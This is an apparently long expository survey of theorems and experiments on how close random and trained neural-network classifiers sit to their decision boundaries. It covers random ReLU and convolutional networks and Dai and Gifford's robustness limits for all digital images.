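As with random inputs, a Lipschitz constant turns this into a distance. Suppose there are two hidden layers of n neurons each, no biases, and weights with variance 2/n. For large n, neither hidden weight matrix stretches any vector by much more than 2√2, and the vector of output weights has length close to √2. The ReLU never increases distances, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 8√2. For an input of length √n, V is 2, and therefore

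P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ 6.4r, approximately.

With probability at least 95%, the input is more than 0.0078 away from the boundary. A random linear classifier satisfies the same bound with the constant 0.80 in place of 6.4. The network's constant is 8 times larger because the bound assumes that both hidden layers stretch the perturbation as much as possible, and each further hidden layer of this kind multiplies the constant by another 2.8.

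These probabilities refer to the draw of the weights. If the input is also random and is independent of the weights, the bound still holds whatever the input's distribution, because it holds for each possible input of that length. If r makes the combined probability 1%, then by Markov's inequality at most 10% of networks have more than 10% of inputs within r of the boundary. The bound requires independence, so it does not apply to an input that someone picks after seeing the weights, or to weights trained on the input.

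### Counting strings of bits

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd found a much sharper estimate for sign vectors. They wanted to explain why trained networks often do well on new data. One conjecture was that random networks tend to compute simple functions, and they took needing to flip many bits to change the label as a sign of simplicity.

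Fix a sign vector x with score z√V, where z is positive, and let y differ from x in h places. Then x·y/n is 1 − 2h/n, and if h is much smaller than n, the correlation between the two scores is about 1 − 2F′(1)h/n. Given f(x), the score f(y) is normal with a mean close to z√V and a variance of about 4F′(1)hV/n. For y to have the other label, f(y) must fall about z√(n/(4F′(1)h)) standard deviations below its mean. This has probability of about

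exp(−nz²/(8F′(1)h)).

There are C(n, h) candidates for y, and the logarithm of that number is about h·ln(n/h). When h is near √n, ln(n/h) is about half of ln n. The expected number of strings at distance h with the other label is therefore about

exp((h/2)·ln n − nz²/(8F′(1)h)).

The exponent changes from negative to positive at

h* = (z/2)·√(n/(F′(1)·ln n)).

Well below h*, the expected number of strings with the other label is close to zero, so there are almost certainly none. For example, let n = 10,000, z = 0.8 and F′(1) = 1. There are about e^41 strings at distance 5, and each has the other label with probability about e^(−164). At distance 20 there are about e^142 strings, and the probability for each is about e^(−43).

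The initial score is normal, so the mean of z is √(2/π), and the mean of h* is

√(n/(2πF′(1)·ln n)).

For a ReLU network, F′(1) is at most 1, and it equals 1 if there are no biases. In that case, the mean for n = 10,000 bits is about 13 flips, which is the mean for majority vote, √(n/(2π)), divided by √(ln n).

The calculation proves only that no string closer than h* has the other label. Beyond h*, the expected number of strings with the other label is enormous, but because neighbouring strings have strongly correlated scores, a few networks with a vast number of such strings could in principle account for the whole average. De Palma and colleagues nevertheless take h* as the actual distance, and their experiments support this.

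We can confirm the formula directly for a random linear classifier. If the weights are standard normal, the score has size z√n. The adversary flips the bits with the largest weights among those that support the current label. If it needs about √n flips, the weights of those bits are all about √(ln n), so each flip moves the score by 2√(ln n). The adversary therefore needs z√n/(2√(ln n)) flips, which is h* with F′(1) = 1. A more exact calculation for 10,000 bits also gives a mean of about 13. Majority vote takes 40 flips because all its weights are equal, so the adversary has no larger weights to target.

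Other activation functions can have a larger F′(1). With one hidden layer and the normalized Hermite polynomial h_p as the activation, F(t) = t^p and F′(1) = p, so the mean distance is smaller by a factor of √p. For tanh, some choices of the variances make F′(1) grow exponentially with the number of layers. The distance still grows as √(n/ln n), but it is multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

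If the bits flip in random order instead, the number of flips before the label changes is proportional to n. Each flip changes the score by a normally distributed amount with variance about 4F′(1)V/n. If these changes were independent, their sum would reach the typical size of the score after about n/(4F′(1)) flips. In simulations with two hidden layers, the label changed after about n/3 flips on average. For 10,000 bits, this is over 3,000 random flips, compared with 13 adversarial ones. If we label each string by an independent coin toss, an adversary almost always needs one flip, and random flipping takes two on average.

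The simulations used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of n neurons each and no biases. For each n, the researchers drew 1,000 random networks and tested one random string on each. At each step, they greedily flipped the bit that moved the score most towards zero. The average distance was 0.405√(n/ln n), close to the predicted 0.399√(n/ln n).

A greedy search could miss the closest string, so it was compared with an exhaustive search for up to 150 bits. With 100 bits, one flip was enough for 38.3% of strings in the exhaustive search and 35.8% in the greedy search, which used different random networks. The exhaustive results imply a mean of at least 2.2 flips for 100 bits, while the formula gives 1.9. Some excess is natural for short strings because the number of flips is rounded up to a whole number.

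### Real perturbations and other architectures

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, by the same three researchers, allows any real perturbation and nearly any architecture. Besides fully connected layers, its theorem covers *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image; pooling layers, which add up the values at neighbouring positions; and connections that skip layers. A convolutional layer computes several numbers, called *channels*, at each position. The theorem describes the limit in which the number of channels in every hidden layer tends to infinity, which makes the score a Gaussian process.

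Let D be the largest change in the score within 1-norm distance r of x. The boundary can be within this distance only if |f(x)| ≤ D. The normal density would bound the probability of this by 0.80·E[D]/√V if D were independent of f(x). Because the two are dependent, the proof splits the score at each nearby point into a multiple of f(x) and a remainder independent of f(x). Dudley's theorem for Gaussian processes bounds the remainder's expected maximum over the ball, and the Borell–TIS inequality shows that the maximum rarely exceeds its mean by much.

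The expected maximum is proportional to r, so the bound on the failure probability is as well. If δ is the failure probability that we are willing to accept, the guaranteed 1-norm distance is

r = δ·‖x‖₂·√π / (M·(12√(ln 4n) + 8·ln n·√(ln 2n) + 2√π)).

M depends on the architecture, not on the variances of the weights and biases. It is the square root of the ratio of the number of positions in the input to the number of positions just before the network flattens its channels into one vector. A fully connected network has M = 1. If pooling shrinks an image of 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7, M is 32 and the guarantee is 32 times smaller.

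Because the normal density is bounded near zero, the guaranteed distance is proportional to the failure probability δ. If the coordinates of x are of order 1, then ‖x‖₂ is of order √n, and the distance is of order δ√n/(ln n)^(3/2).

The researchers point out that the constants are far from sharp. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, M = 1 and an input of length 100, the guaranteed 1-norm distance is only 0.032. For a random linear classifier, the distance is |w·x| divided by the largest absolute weight. With probability 95%, it exceeds about 1.6, which is 50 times the guaranteed distance.

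The result extends to every p-norm, because the 1-norm of a perturbation is at most n^(1 − 1/p) times its p-norm. Up to logarithms, the p-norm distance is at least of order n^(1/p − 1/2), which is constant for p = 2 and of order 1/√n for p = ∞. An input with coordinates of order 1 has a p-norm of order n^(1/p), so the perturbation's relative size is at least of order 1/√n for every p. For fully connected networks with few layers, the Lipschitz argument above gives a better constant in the 2-norm. But its bound in the 1-norm is far below √n, because it doesn't take into account how little a perturbation with a small 1-norm can change the output when the weights are of similar size.

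The theorem also shows that, for a direction chosen without looking at the weights, the label stays the same along a segment of length πδ‖x‖₂/(2M + π) with probability at least 1 − δ. For M = 1 and δ = 0.05, this length is about 3% of ‖x‖₂ in any dimension. The proof uses Rice's formula, which gives the average number of times a Gaussian process crosses zero along a line.

To test the predictions, the researchers attacked random networks with skip connections on three-channel images whose pixels were uniformly random between 0 and 1. For each image size, they drew 200 networks and attacked each at 10 inputs, using several algorithms and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. The median distance grew as √n in the 1-norm, stayed roughly constant in the 2-norm and shrank as 1/√n in the ∞-norm. Three other architectures behaved similarly. An attack gives only an upper bound on R(x), but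 the attacks seem unlikely to have missed the true distance in a way that reproduced all three predicted rates.

### Why small perturbations exist

The lower bounds don't show whether a given input could be much farther from the boundary. The upper limits that hold for every classifier don't either, because they concern random inputs and require both labels to be reasonably common. For random networks, the question can be answered because the score is almost linear near x.

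Let G be the length of the gradient of f at x, and suppose the gradient changes by at most G/2 within distance 2|f(x)|/G of x. Then if we move from x in a straight line, along the gradient at x when f(x) is negative and against it when f(x) is positive, the score approaches zero at a rate of at least G/2, so we reach the boundary within a distance of 2|f(x)|/G.

In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) is the dot product of x with the gradient at x. When the weights are random, the gradient points in a uniformly random direction, which in n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to x. So |f(x)| is typically about G‖x‖₂/√n, and the distance to the boundary is of order ‖x‖₂/√n. If the gradient barely changes over this distance, R(x) has nearly the same distribution as for a random linear classifier.

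A proof has to show that the gradient is not too short and that it changes little near x. For ReLU networks, both steps need anti-concentration bounds on short intervals, also called small-ball estimates. These bounds concern the neurons rather than the final score.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind, for networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. A ReLU neuron with a negative input is off and contributes nothing to the gradient. In the worst case, the neurons with the largest weights are all off, so they bound from below the sum of the smallest squares among n standard normal variables. Few normal variables are close to zero, so even a small fixed fraction of the squares adds up to a fixed fraction of n. For example, the smaller half contributes about 7%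 of the total.

So the gradient isn't short anywhere within a distance of order √(ln n) of an input of length √n. Following the gradient over such a distance is enough to change the label, so the perturbation's relative size is of order √(ln n/n).

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) treats networks with one hidden layer, which can be much wider than the input. When the activation function is smooth, the gradient changes at a rate of only order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For an input of length √n, the score is therefore almost linear at all distances much smaller than √n. The boundary is at a distance of order 1, so one step along the gradient is enough to cross it.

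With the ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron turns on or off. Let w be the weight vector of a neuron, scaled so that w·x is standard normal. A perturbation δ of length r can switch the neuron only if |w·x| ≤ |w·δ|. Since |w·δ| rarely exceeds r√(2·ln n/n), the bound on the normal density near zero gives a switching probability of at most

r√(2·ln n/n) + 1/n.

For n = 10,000 and r = 1, this bound is 4.3%. The exact probability is the angle between x and x + δ divided by π, which is at most 0.3%. Both figures are for a perturbation fixed in advance. To cover an adversary who knows the weights, the proof applies similar bounds to a fine grid of perturbations and adds up the failure probabilities, which is why it restricts the width.

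Bubeck and colleagues also point out that for the ReLU the step could follow a direction that depends only on the weights, so the same direction, up to its sign, changes the label of most inputs. In their experiments, a step along the gradient changed the label in all 10,000 samples once the input dimension and the width of the single hidden layer were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger.

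*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Except with probability δ, the perturbation's relative size is at most of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). This bound depends on δ much more weakly than the lower bound does, because the two bounds concern opposite ends of the distribution. A standard normal variable is within a small distance t of zero with probability roughly proportional to t, but it exceeds a large t in absolute value with probability about e^(−t²/2).

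The theorem requires the smallest width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest, and the exponent in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and a constant of 1, every width would have to be at least about 10^780. The theorem therefore does not cover networks of realistic size, and the evidence for those comes from the experiments.

Bartlett and colleagues also show that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of n, a random ReLU network computes an essentially constant function, so there is no nearby boundary. This fits the correlations between scores, which approach 1 as layers are added. They leave open how the distance to the boundary changes between these two regimes.

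The Gaussian-process bounds hold for infinitely wide networks, while the upper bounds of 2021 exclude widths exponential in n. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the restriction on width for networks with one hidden layer. They showed that as n and the width tend to infinity, at any relative rates, a perturbation of vanishing relative size changes the label with probability tending to 1.

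### Convolutional networks

The weights of a convolutional layer repeat at every position, so the methods for fully connected layers do not carry over directly. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, gives a short argument that doesn't use near-linearity. Let the input have s positions with d channels each, so that n = sd. Rotating the d channels in the same way at every position doesn't change the distribution of a random first layer's output. A random network at a fixed input x therefore behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated copy of x, and an isoperimetric inequality for rotations applies. If both labels are common among the rotated copies, almost every copy is close to a copy with the other label.

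If every activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−t) = −σ(t), then −x has the opposite score to x. For even d, −x is one of the rotated copies, so each label covers half of them unless some scores are exactly zero. In this case only the first layer has to be random, and the other layers can have any depth, width and weights, as long as the first layer is drawn independently of them. For ReLU networks of fixed depth, Daniely has to prove that neither label is too rare. He takes about √(ln d) random copies and shows that, with probability tending to 1, their scores differ enough for the largest to be positive and the smallest negative. Each label therefore covers at least a fraction 1/ln d of the copies for most networks.

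For odd activations, the relative size of the perturbation is at most τ/√(d − 2) with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), unless the score at x is exactly zero. A probability of 95% requires τ = 10.9. For a fully connected first layer with 10,000 inputs, the bound is then 11% of the input's length, compared with 2% for a random linear classifier.

For convolutional layers, d is the number of channels per position. A colour photograph has only three, too few for the theorem to be useful. We could cut a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 and treat each patch as one position with 768 channels, which gives a bound of 39%. The bound improves to as little as 3% if the patches are nearly perpendicular to one another, but patches of a photograph all contain some overall brightness and tend to be similar.

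Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, again used the near-linearity of random networks and found adversarial perturbations of order 1/√n, where n counts all positions and channels. A single gradient step changes the label with probability at least 95%. The main difficulty is showing that a random convolutional layer does not stretch any input by more than a constant factor. To do this, they split the input into spatial frequencies, as in a Fourier transform. The layer acts on each frequency separately, so standard bounds for small random matrices apply to each one. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU itself. It also requires the number of input channels to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions.

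The table lists the assumptions and the perturbation's size relative to the input, up to constants.

| Result | Network | Depth | Width | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the one before | √(ln n/n) |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, smooth or ReLU | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in n; for ReLU, between n·(ln n)² and exp(n^0.24) | 1/√n |
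| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed | Smallest above a power of the logarithm of the largest | 1/√n |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general activations | One hidden layer | Any, if it tends to infinity | Tends to 0 |
| Daniely, odd activations | Random convolutional first layer | Any | Any | 1/√d |
| Daniely, ReLU | Convolutional | Fixed | Channels grow faster than ln n | (ln d)/√d |
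| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth | Fixed | Channels at least of order ln s, and at most a fixed multiple of the previous layer's | 1/√n |

### What carries over to trained networks

Daniely and Schacham argue that these theorems, unlike the limits for all classifiers, explain why networks are fooled by tiny changes to natural images. People aren't fooled by such changes, so a robust classifier presumably exists for these images, yet networks don't learn it. The results for random networks show that fragility doesn't require a flaw in the training data or the training method, because it is present before training, for any input.

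Training could still remove this vulnerability to small perturbations or make it worse. For example, a network that has learned to output the last bit of its input is one bit flip from the decision boundary at every input, and one that has memorized two nearly identical images with different labels must have a boundary between them. In both cases the weights depend on the data, so the calculation for random weights no longer applies.

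De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. On random strings of bits, the distance stayed close to the value for untrained networks, about 4.3 flips, but on real digits it was much larger. In another test with 20 networks, the average distance was 10.5 flips for correctly classified test images and 2.3 for misclassified ones.

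Their later experiments measured 1-norm distances for networks with skip connections. Training made little difference to the distance for real images of handwritten digits, but it reduced the distance by a factor of about three for CIFAR-10 photographs, which the researchers divided into two groups of five classes. The CIFAR-10 networks classified 98.8% of the training images correctly but only 82.5% of the test images, and the researchers suggest that the networks may have relied on noise-like signals.

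Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to distinguish odd from even digits, scaling every image to length 28 so that ‖x‖₂/√n was 1. For most of 1,000 images, they found a perturbation only a few units long. In these small examples, the perturbations therefore have the same order of magnitude as those for random networks, but the constant factor depends on the data.

De Palma and colleagues describe one kind of training that preserves their guarantee. Suppose a random network generates the true labels, and we draw our classifier from the same distribution of networks, conditioned on agreeing with the training labels. Averaged over the possible true labels, our classifier then has the same distribution as an untrained network. But in this setting the true labels have a boundary just as close to each input as the classifier's, so a small perturbation may well change the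 correct answer too, which almost never happens with photographs.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied trained networks whose weights remain partly random because all training inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training. They proved that the trained network has large gradients in these perpendicular directions, and that small perturbations along them change the label it assigns. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalizing large weights during training, can make the network more robust in those directions.

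## A matching pair of bounds for all digital images, 2021 to 2023

A theorem about every possible classifier covers trained networks, which theorems about random weights don't, but it requires the image to be random instead. Dai and Gifford (2023) proved a theorem of this kind in *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers*, giving an upper limit on robustness for all digital images of a given size. They also used anti-concentration to show that a very simple classifier comes within a constant factor of the limit. Their preprint, *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, dates from 2021, and its earlier version has weaker constants and a longer discussion of human vision.

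### A finite space of images

An n-by-n image has h channels per pixel, where h is 1 for grey images and 3 for colour. Each channel has b bits, so it takes one of 2^b evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. (In this section b is a number of bits, not a threshold.) We write N = n²h for the total number of channel values, so √N = n√h. For a 224-by-224 colour image, N is 150,528 and √N is about 388.

There are 2^(Nb) such images. Drawing one uniformly at random means drawing every channel value independently and uniformly, and the result looks like television static.

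A *class* is the set of all images that share a label. Dai and Gifford call a class *interesting* if it isn't empty and contains at most half of all images. At most one class can contain more than half, and such a class consists largely of static. A class is *r-robust* to changes of size d if at least a fraction r of its images keep their label under every change of size d or less. The changed image must also be a digital image with the same number of bits. For r = 1/2, the largest such d is essentially the median of R(x) over the class.

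### The limit for every classifier

For every classifier and every c > 0, no interesting class is 2e^(−2c²)-robust to changes in c√N + 2 channels. If we choose c to make 2e^(−2c²) equal to a given r, the number of channels is

√(N·ln(2/r)/2) + 2.

For a 224-by-224 colour image and r = 1/2, this is about 325. So changing 325 of the 150,528 channel values is enough to change the label of more than half the images in any interesting class, whatever the classifier. Changing 633 is enough for more than 99% of them.

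The same numbers are upper bounds on the 1-norm, because no channel can change by more than 1. For larger p, the p-norm is at most the p-th root of the number of changed channels.

The proof treats the images as the points of a *Hamming graph*, which joins two images if they differ in exactly one channel, so the number of steps between two images is the number of channels in which they differ. Let C be an interesting class, and let C′ be the set of its images that need more than d changes to leave C. The set of all images within d steps of C′ then lies inside C. An isoperimetric theorem for Hamming graphs gives a minimum size for this set. If d were c√N + 2 and C′ made up a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of C, that minimum would be larger than the size of C, which is a contradiction.

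The earlier version of the preprint needed only Harper's theorem on the binary cube. Each image becomes a string of Nb bits, and about c√(Nb) bit flips are enough to move all but a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of an interesting class. Since one bit flip changes at most one channel, the same number of channel changes is enough. The extra factor of √b weakens the bound, raising the 325 to 916 at 8 bits.

For the 1-norm, the earlier version removed that factor by assigning bit strings to brightness levels in order of their number of ones, a step that the Hamming graph argument makes unnecessary. Flipping one bit changes the number of ones by one, so the brightness can only move within two neighbouring groups of strings, where the strings in each group have the same number of ones. By the central binomial bound, each group contains fewer than 2^b/√b of the 2^b strings, so one flip changes the brightness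 by at most 4/√b. The resulting 1-norm limit is 4c√N + 8, which no longer grows with b. But 4/√b is less than 1 only above 16 bits, and for 8-bit images the limit is 1,300, which is worse than the plain 916.

In the theorem of Diochnos and colleagues for random bits, the required number of flips can grow faster than √N if the error region's share of the space tends to zero. Dai and Gifford measure the robust images as a share of their class, so their limit holds however small the class is. This matters because a class such as "parachute" presumably occupies a minute share of the space of images.

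### A classifier that adds up the brightness

To show that no universal limit can be much lower, Dai and Gifford use a classifier that adds up all N channel values and outputs 0 if the sum S is less than N/2 and 1 otherwise. By symmetry, S is as likely to be below N/2 as above it, so the dark class (label 0) contains at most half of all images and is interesting.

A change of 1-norm d raises S by at most d, so a dark image keeps its label if S + d < N/2. We need to show that S is rarely just below N/2. With one bit per channel, S is the number of heads in N fair coin tosses, and the central binomial bound is enough. With more bits, the leading bit of each channel is still a fair coin toss, and two lemmas justify treating the remaining bits as added noise.

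**Noise does not thin the lower tail.** Let B be the number of heads in N fair tosses, and let D be a discrete random variable that is independent of B and symmetric about zero. If t is less than N/2 and lies halfway between two whole numbers, then

P(B + D ≤ t) ≥ P(B < t).

To prove this, we compare the cases that the noise moves below t (gains) with those that it moves above t (losses). Gains start from B = t + r and losses from B = t − r, where r is 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on. For a given r, the gain has probability P(D ≤ −r)·P(B = t + r) and the loss has probability P(D > r)·P(B = t − r).

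By symmetry, P(D ≤ −r) equals P(D ≥ r), which is at least P(D > r). Because t is below N/2, t + r is closer to N/2 than t − r is, so B is at least as likely to equal t + r as t − r. The gain is therefore at least as large as the loss for every r, and summing over r proves the lemma.

**The lower tail of a sum.** Let X₁, …, X_N be independent and uniform on the same 2k evenly spaced points, with a distance ℓ between the first point and the last. Let μ be the mean of their sum. Then for every t > 0,

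P(X₁ + … + X_N ≤ μ − t + ℓ) > 1/2 − 2t/(ℓ√N).

If t ≤ ℓ, the left-hand side is at least 1/2 by symmetry. Otherwise, let u = t − ℓ > 0. Number the points from 0 to 2k − 1. A uniformly random number in this range has the form kY + Z, where Y is a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1, and Z is independent of Y and uniform on 0, …, k − 1. Y determines the half of the range, and Z the position within it.

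Let B be the sum of the N coin tosses, and let D be the sum of the N variables Z, minus its mean and divided by k. Since neighbouring points are ℓ/(2k − 1) apart,

X₁ + … + X_N − μ = g·(B − N/2 + D), with g = kℓ/(2k − 1).

Because g is always greater than ℓ/2, the sum is at most μ − u whenever B + D is at most N/2 − 2u/ℓ. Let τ be the largest half-integer that is at most N/2 − 2u/ℓ, so that τ > N/2 − 2u/ℓ − 1. By the first lemma, the sum is at most μ − u with probability at least P(B < τ).

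We get P(B < τ) by subtracting from 1/2 the probability that B lies between τ and N/2. If N is even, we subtract only half of the probability that B equals N/2. Counting that value as half, there are N/2 − τ values in this range, and each has probability at most p(N), the largest binomial probability. Hence

P(B < τ) ≥ 1/2 − (N/2 − τ)·p(N) > 1/2 − (2u/ℓ + 1)·p(N).

Since u = t − ℓ, the last bracket equals 2t/ℓ − 1. Replacing it with 2t/ℓ, and p(N) with the larger 1/√N, gives the lemma.

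For the image classifier, ℓ is 1, μ is N/2 and 2k is 2^b. With t = c√N, the lemma gives

P(S ≤ N/2 − c√N + 1) > 1/2 − 2c.

All these images keep their label under any change of 1-norm c√N − 2, because S would still be at most N/2 − 1. The dark class has probability at most 1/2, so more than a fraction 1 − 4c of its images keep their label under changes of this size. The same is true if the adversary changes c√N − 2 channels by any amount, since each channel can contribute at most 1 to the 1-norm.

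In terms of r, the class is r-robust to changes of size (1 − r)√N/4 − 2. Integrating gives the average. For any s between 0 and √N/4 − 2, at least a fraction 1 − 4(s + 2)/√N of the class has a robustness distance above s. The area under this line is √N/8 − 2 + 8/√N, so the mean distance in the dark class is at least

√h·n/8 − 2.

### How much room is left

For a 224-by-224 colour image, the guarantee at r = 1/2 and the lower bound on the mean are both about 46 channel changes, and the limit for all classifiers is 325. The limit is about seven times the guarantee, but both grow in proportion to the side length n, while the number of channel values grows in proportion to n². For a colour photograph of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, the limit is about 5,770 changes among 48 million channel values.

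Two random 8-bit images of the smaller size differ in nearly all their 150,528 channels, and the 1-norm of their difference is about 50,000. Even the upper limit of 325 is less than 1% of either number. Dai and Gifford show that the ratio of the required change to the average distance between images tends to zero in every fixed p-norm.

Because the sum classifier attains the order √N, no theorem that covers all classifiers can show that, for example, log n changes are enough. A proof that trained networks are this fragile would have to use properties specific to them.

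A normal approximation shows how loose the proof's bound is for the sum classifier. At 8 bits, the variance of each channel value is about 0.084, so the standard deviation of S is 112. The median 1-norm distance is then about 76 and the mean about 90. The median number of channel changes is also about 76, because a random image has about 588 completely black channels, and the adversary can make each one fully bright.

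The bound is 46 instead of 76 for three reasons. Keeping only the leading bit of each channel ignores the additional spread from the other bits and lowers the median to 66. Treating every binomial probability as equal to the largest lowers it further, to about 60. Replacing p(N), which is close to 0.80/√N, with 1/√N accounts for most of the remaining difference.

A different classifier counts the channels brighter than 1/2 and compares this number with N/2. It is harder to fool than the sum classifier if we count channel changes, because the adversary must change about 131 channels for a typical image. But the adversary can choose channels just below or just above 1/2 and move each by a single brightness level. At 8 bits, the 131 changes have a total 1-norm of only about 0.5, compared with 76 for the sum classifier.

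With one bit per channel, both classifiers are majority vote, and Harper's theorem implies that essentially no balanced classifier has a median above 131. For these images, the limit of 325 is two and a half times too high because the estimate 2e^(−2c²) is crude for shares as large as one half. When only 1% of the class may survive, the limit of 633 is closer to majority vote's figure of about 500.

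### Finer brightness levels

Unlike the bounds for channel changes and for the 1-norm, the bounds for p-norms with p ≥ 2 depend on the number of bits, because an adversary who can move each channel by a small amount can spread a change over many channels. Dai and Gifford prove that no interesting class is 2e^(−c²/2)-robust to changes of p-norm (c + 2√N/2^b)^(2/p).

For p = 2, the proof extends the labels from the grid of digital images to the whole unit cube. It divides the cube into small cells of side 2^(−b), places one digital image at the centre of each, and gives every point in a cell the label of that image. A random image in the class is at most √N/2^(b+1) in 2-norm from a random point in its cell. An isoperimetric inequality for the unit cube then shows that all but a fraction 2e^(−c²/2) of these random points have a point with another label within distance c. Moving from that point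 to the centre of its cell, which is a digital image with the same label, adds at most another √N/2^(b+1). The centres are slightly closer together than the original brightness levels, and the stated bound is large enough to cover this difference.

As b grows, the second term vanishes and the limit in the 2-norm tends to the constant c, regardless of the number of pixels. The following table lists all of Dai and Gifford's bounds in terms of r.

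| Norm | No interesting class is r-robust at this size | The sum classifier's dark class is r-robust at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | √(N·ln(2/r)/2) + 2 | (1 − r)√N/4 − 2 |
| p ≥ 2 | The smaller of (√(N·ln(2/r)/2) + 2)^(1/p) and (√(2·ln(2/r)) + 2√N/2^b)^(2/p) | ((1 − r)√N/4 − 2)^(1/p)/(2^b − 1) |

For an 8-bit colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with r = 1/2 and p = 2, the upper bound is 4.7 and the lower bound is only 0.027. The lower bound is small because the proof counts the changed channels and assumes each moved by the smallest possible step, 1/(2^b − 1). If every channel moved so little, the adversary would have to change far more channels to raise the sum.

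We can recover most of this loss because every nonzero change δᵢ is at least s = 1/(2^b − 1) in absolute value, so |δᵢ|^p ≥ s^(p−1)·|δᵢ|. An adversary that needs a 1-norm above d therefore needs a p-norm above (s^(p−1)·d)^(1/p). For p = 2, this bound is √d divided by √(2^b − 1) instead of by 2^b − 1, which raises the lower bound in the example from 0.027 to 0.43.

The next table compares the upper limit with the median distance for the sum classifier, both in the 2-norm. The medians come from a normal approximation, on the assumption that the adversary spreads the change as evenly as the brightness levels allow.

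| Bits per channel | Upper limit at r = 1/2 | Median for the sum classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 0.19 |

With one bit, the adversary has to turn about 131 black channels white. With 8 bits, it can raise about 19,000 channels by one level each. This adds the necessary brightness to the sum with a much shorter perturbation. At 16 bits, the levels are so fine that the distance is almost the same as for continuous brightness.

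Dai and Gifford leave open how the limit depends on b. In their bound, the part that shrinks with b grows as n^(2/p), but they suspect it should grow only as n^(1/p). In the 2-norm, the upper and lower bounds match up to constants once 2^b exceeds √N. The upper limit is then at most √(2·ln(2/r)) + 2, and since the 2-norm of a change is at least its 1-norm divided by √N, the sum classifier guarantees at least (1 − r)/4 − 2/√N. Neither bound grows with the size of the image. For a fixed number of bits, both bounds grow as √n, but their constants differ by a factor of order 2^(b/2), even with the improved lower bound.

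The upper limit is uninformative for the ∞-norm because it tends to 1, the whole range from black to white, as p grows. The sum classifier, however, is extremely fragile in that norm. Raising every channel that isn't already fully bright by one of 255 steps adds about 588 to S, which is more than five standard deviations, so this invisible change turns practically every dark image into a bright one.

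### People as classifiers

Dai and Gifford point out that a person is a classifier too. They imagine someone who views images on a monitor and gives each one a single label from a list, or no label. The system records every answer and repeats it if the image appears again, so each image has only one answer. Anyone could build this system, and the bounds apply to it as to any other classifier.

If the person gives no label to static, more than half of all images have no label, and the labelled images together form an interesting class. Most labelled images must then be within order n channel changes of an unlabelled image.

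This sounds wrong, since people don't usually lose sight of a truck because a few hundred pixels have changed. The earlier version of the preprint explains it with line drawings. A line across an n-by-n image covers only about n pixels, and people recognize objects from a few lines. In one example, a 447-pixel drawing of a parachute is clearly recognizable whether it is placed over a photograph of a truck or over static. In a 224-by-224 image, 447 pixels would be less than 1% of the total, so the change would be small in the 0-norm even though it is easy to see.

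The drawing over static also shows what a typical labelled image looks like. If we fix the 447 pixels of the drawing in a 224-by-224 colour image with 8 bits per channel, the other pixels can take almost any value, which leaves about 2^1,193,000 images. Dai and Gifford roughly estimate that there are about 2^602,000 photographs, because lossless compression about halves the size of a typical file. Almost all images in which a person sees something are therefore faint figures in static, and erasing a few lines makes them meaningless. Dai and Gifford connect this with the human tendency to see faces in random patterns, but the theorem does not depend on that tendency.

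*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* gives a limit that applies to people as well as machine classifiers, for images from a smooth generator. These images might resemble photographs. Dai and Gifford's limit needs no generator, but it describes most of all possible digital images, and photographs are a tiny fraction of those.

Dai and Gifford conclude from the example of line drawings that the p-norm of a change is a poor measure of how noticeable the change is. They propose training classifiers to be sensitive to small changes that people notice. An adversary looking for the nearest image that the classifier labels differently might then find one that people would also label differently.

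As a first test, they trained networks on handwritten digits with random pixels switched on in the background, then flipped pixels until the network's answer changed. The flipped pixels fell on the strokes of the digit far more often than they would by chance, and turning a 6 into a 5 tended to erase the loop at the lower left. But this overlap doesn't show that a person would read the altered image as the new digit, which the proposal requires.

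### Almost every image is static

The main objection to applying the theorem to photographs is that a uniformly random image almost never resembles one. A random 8-bit colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an average brightness outside the range 0.49 to 0.51 with probability below 10^(−38), while photographs often fall outside that range. A statement that holds for 99% of the images in a class can therefore be false for every photograph in it.

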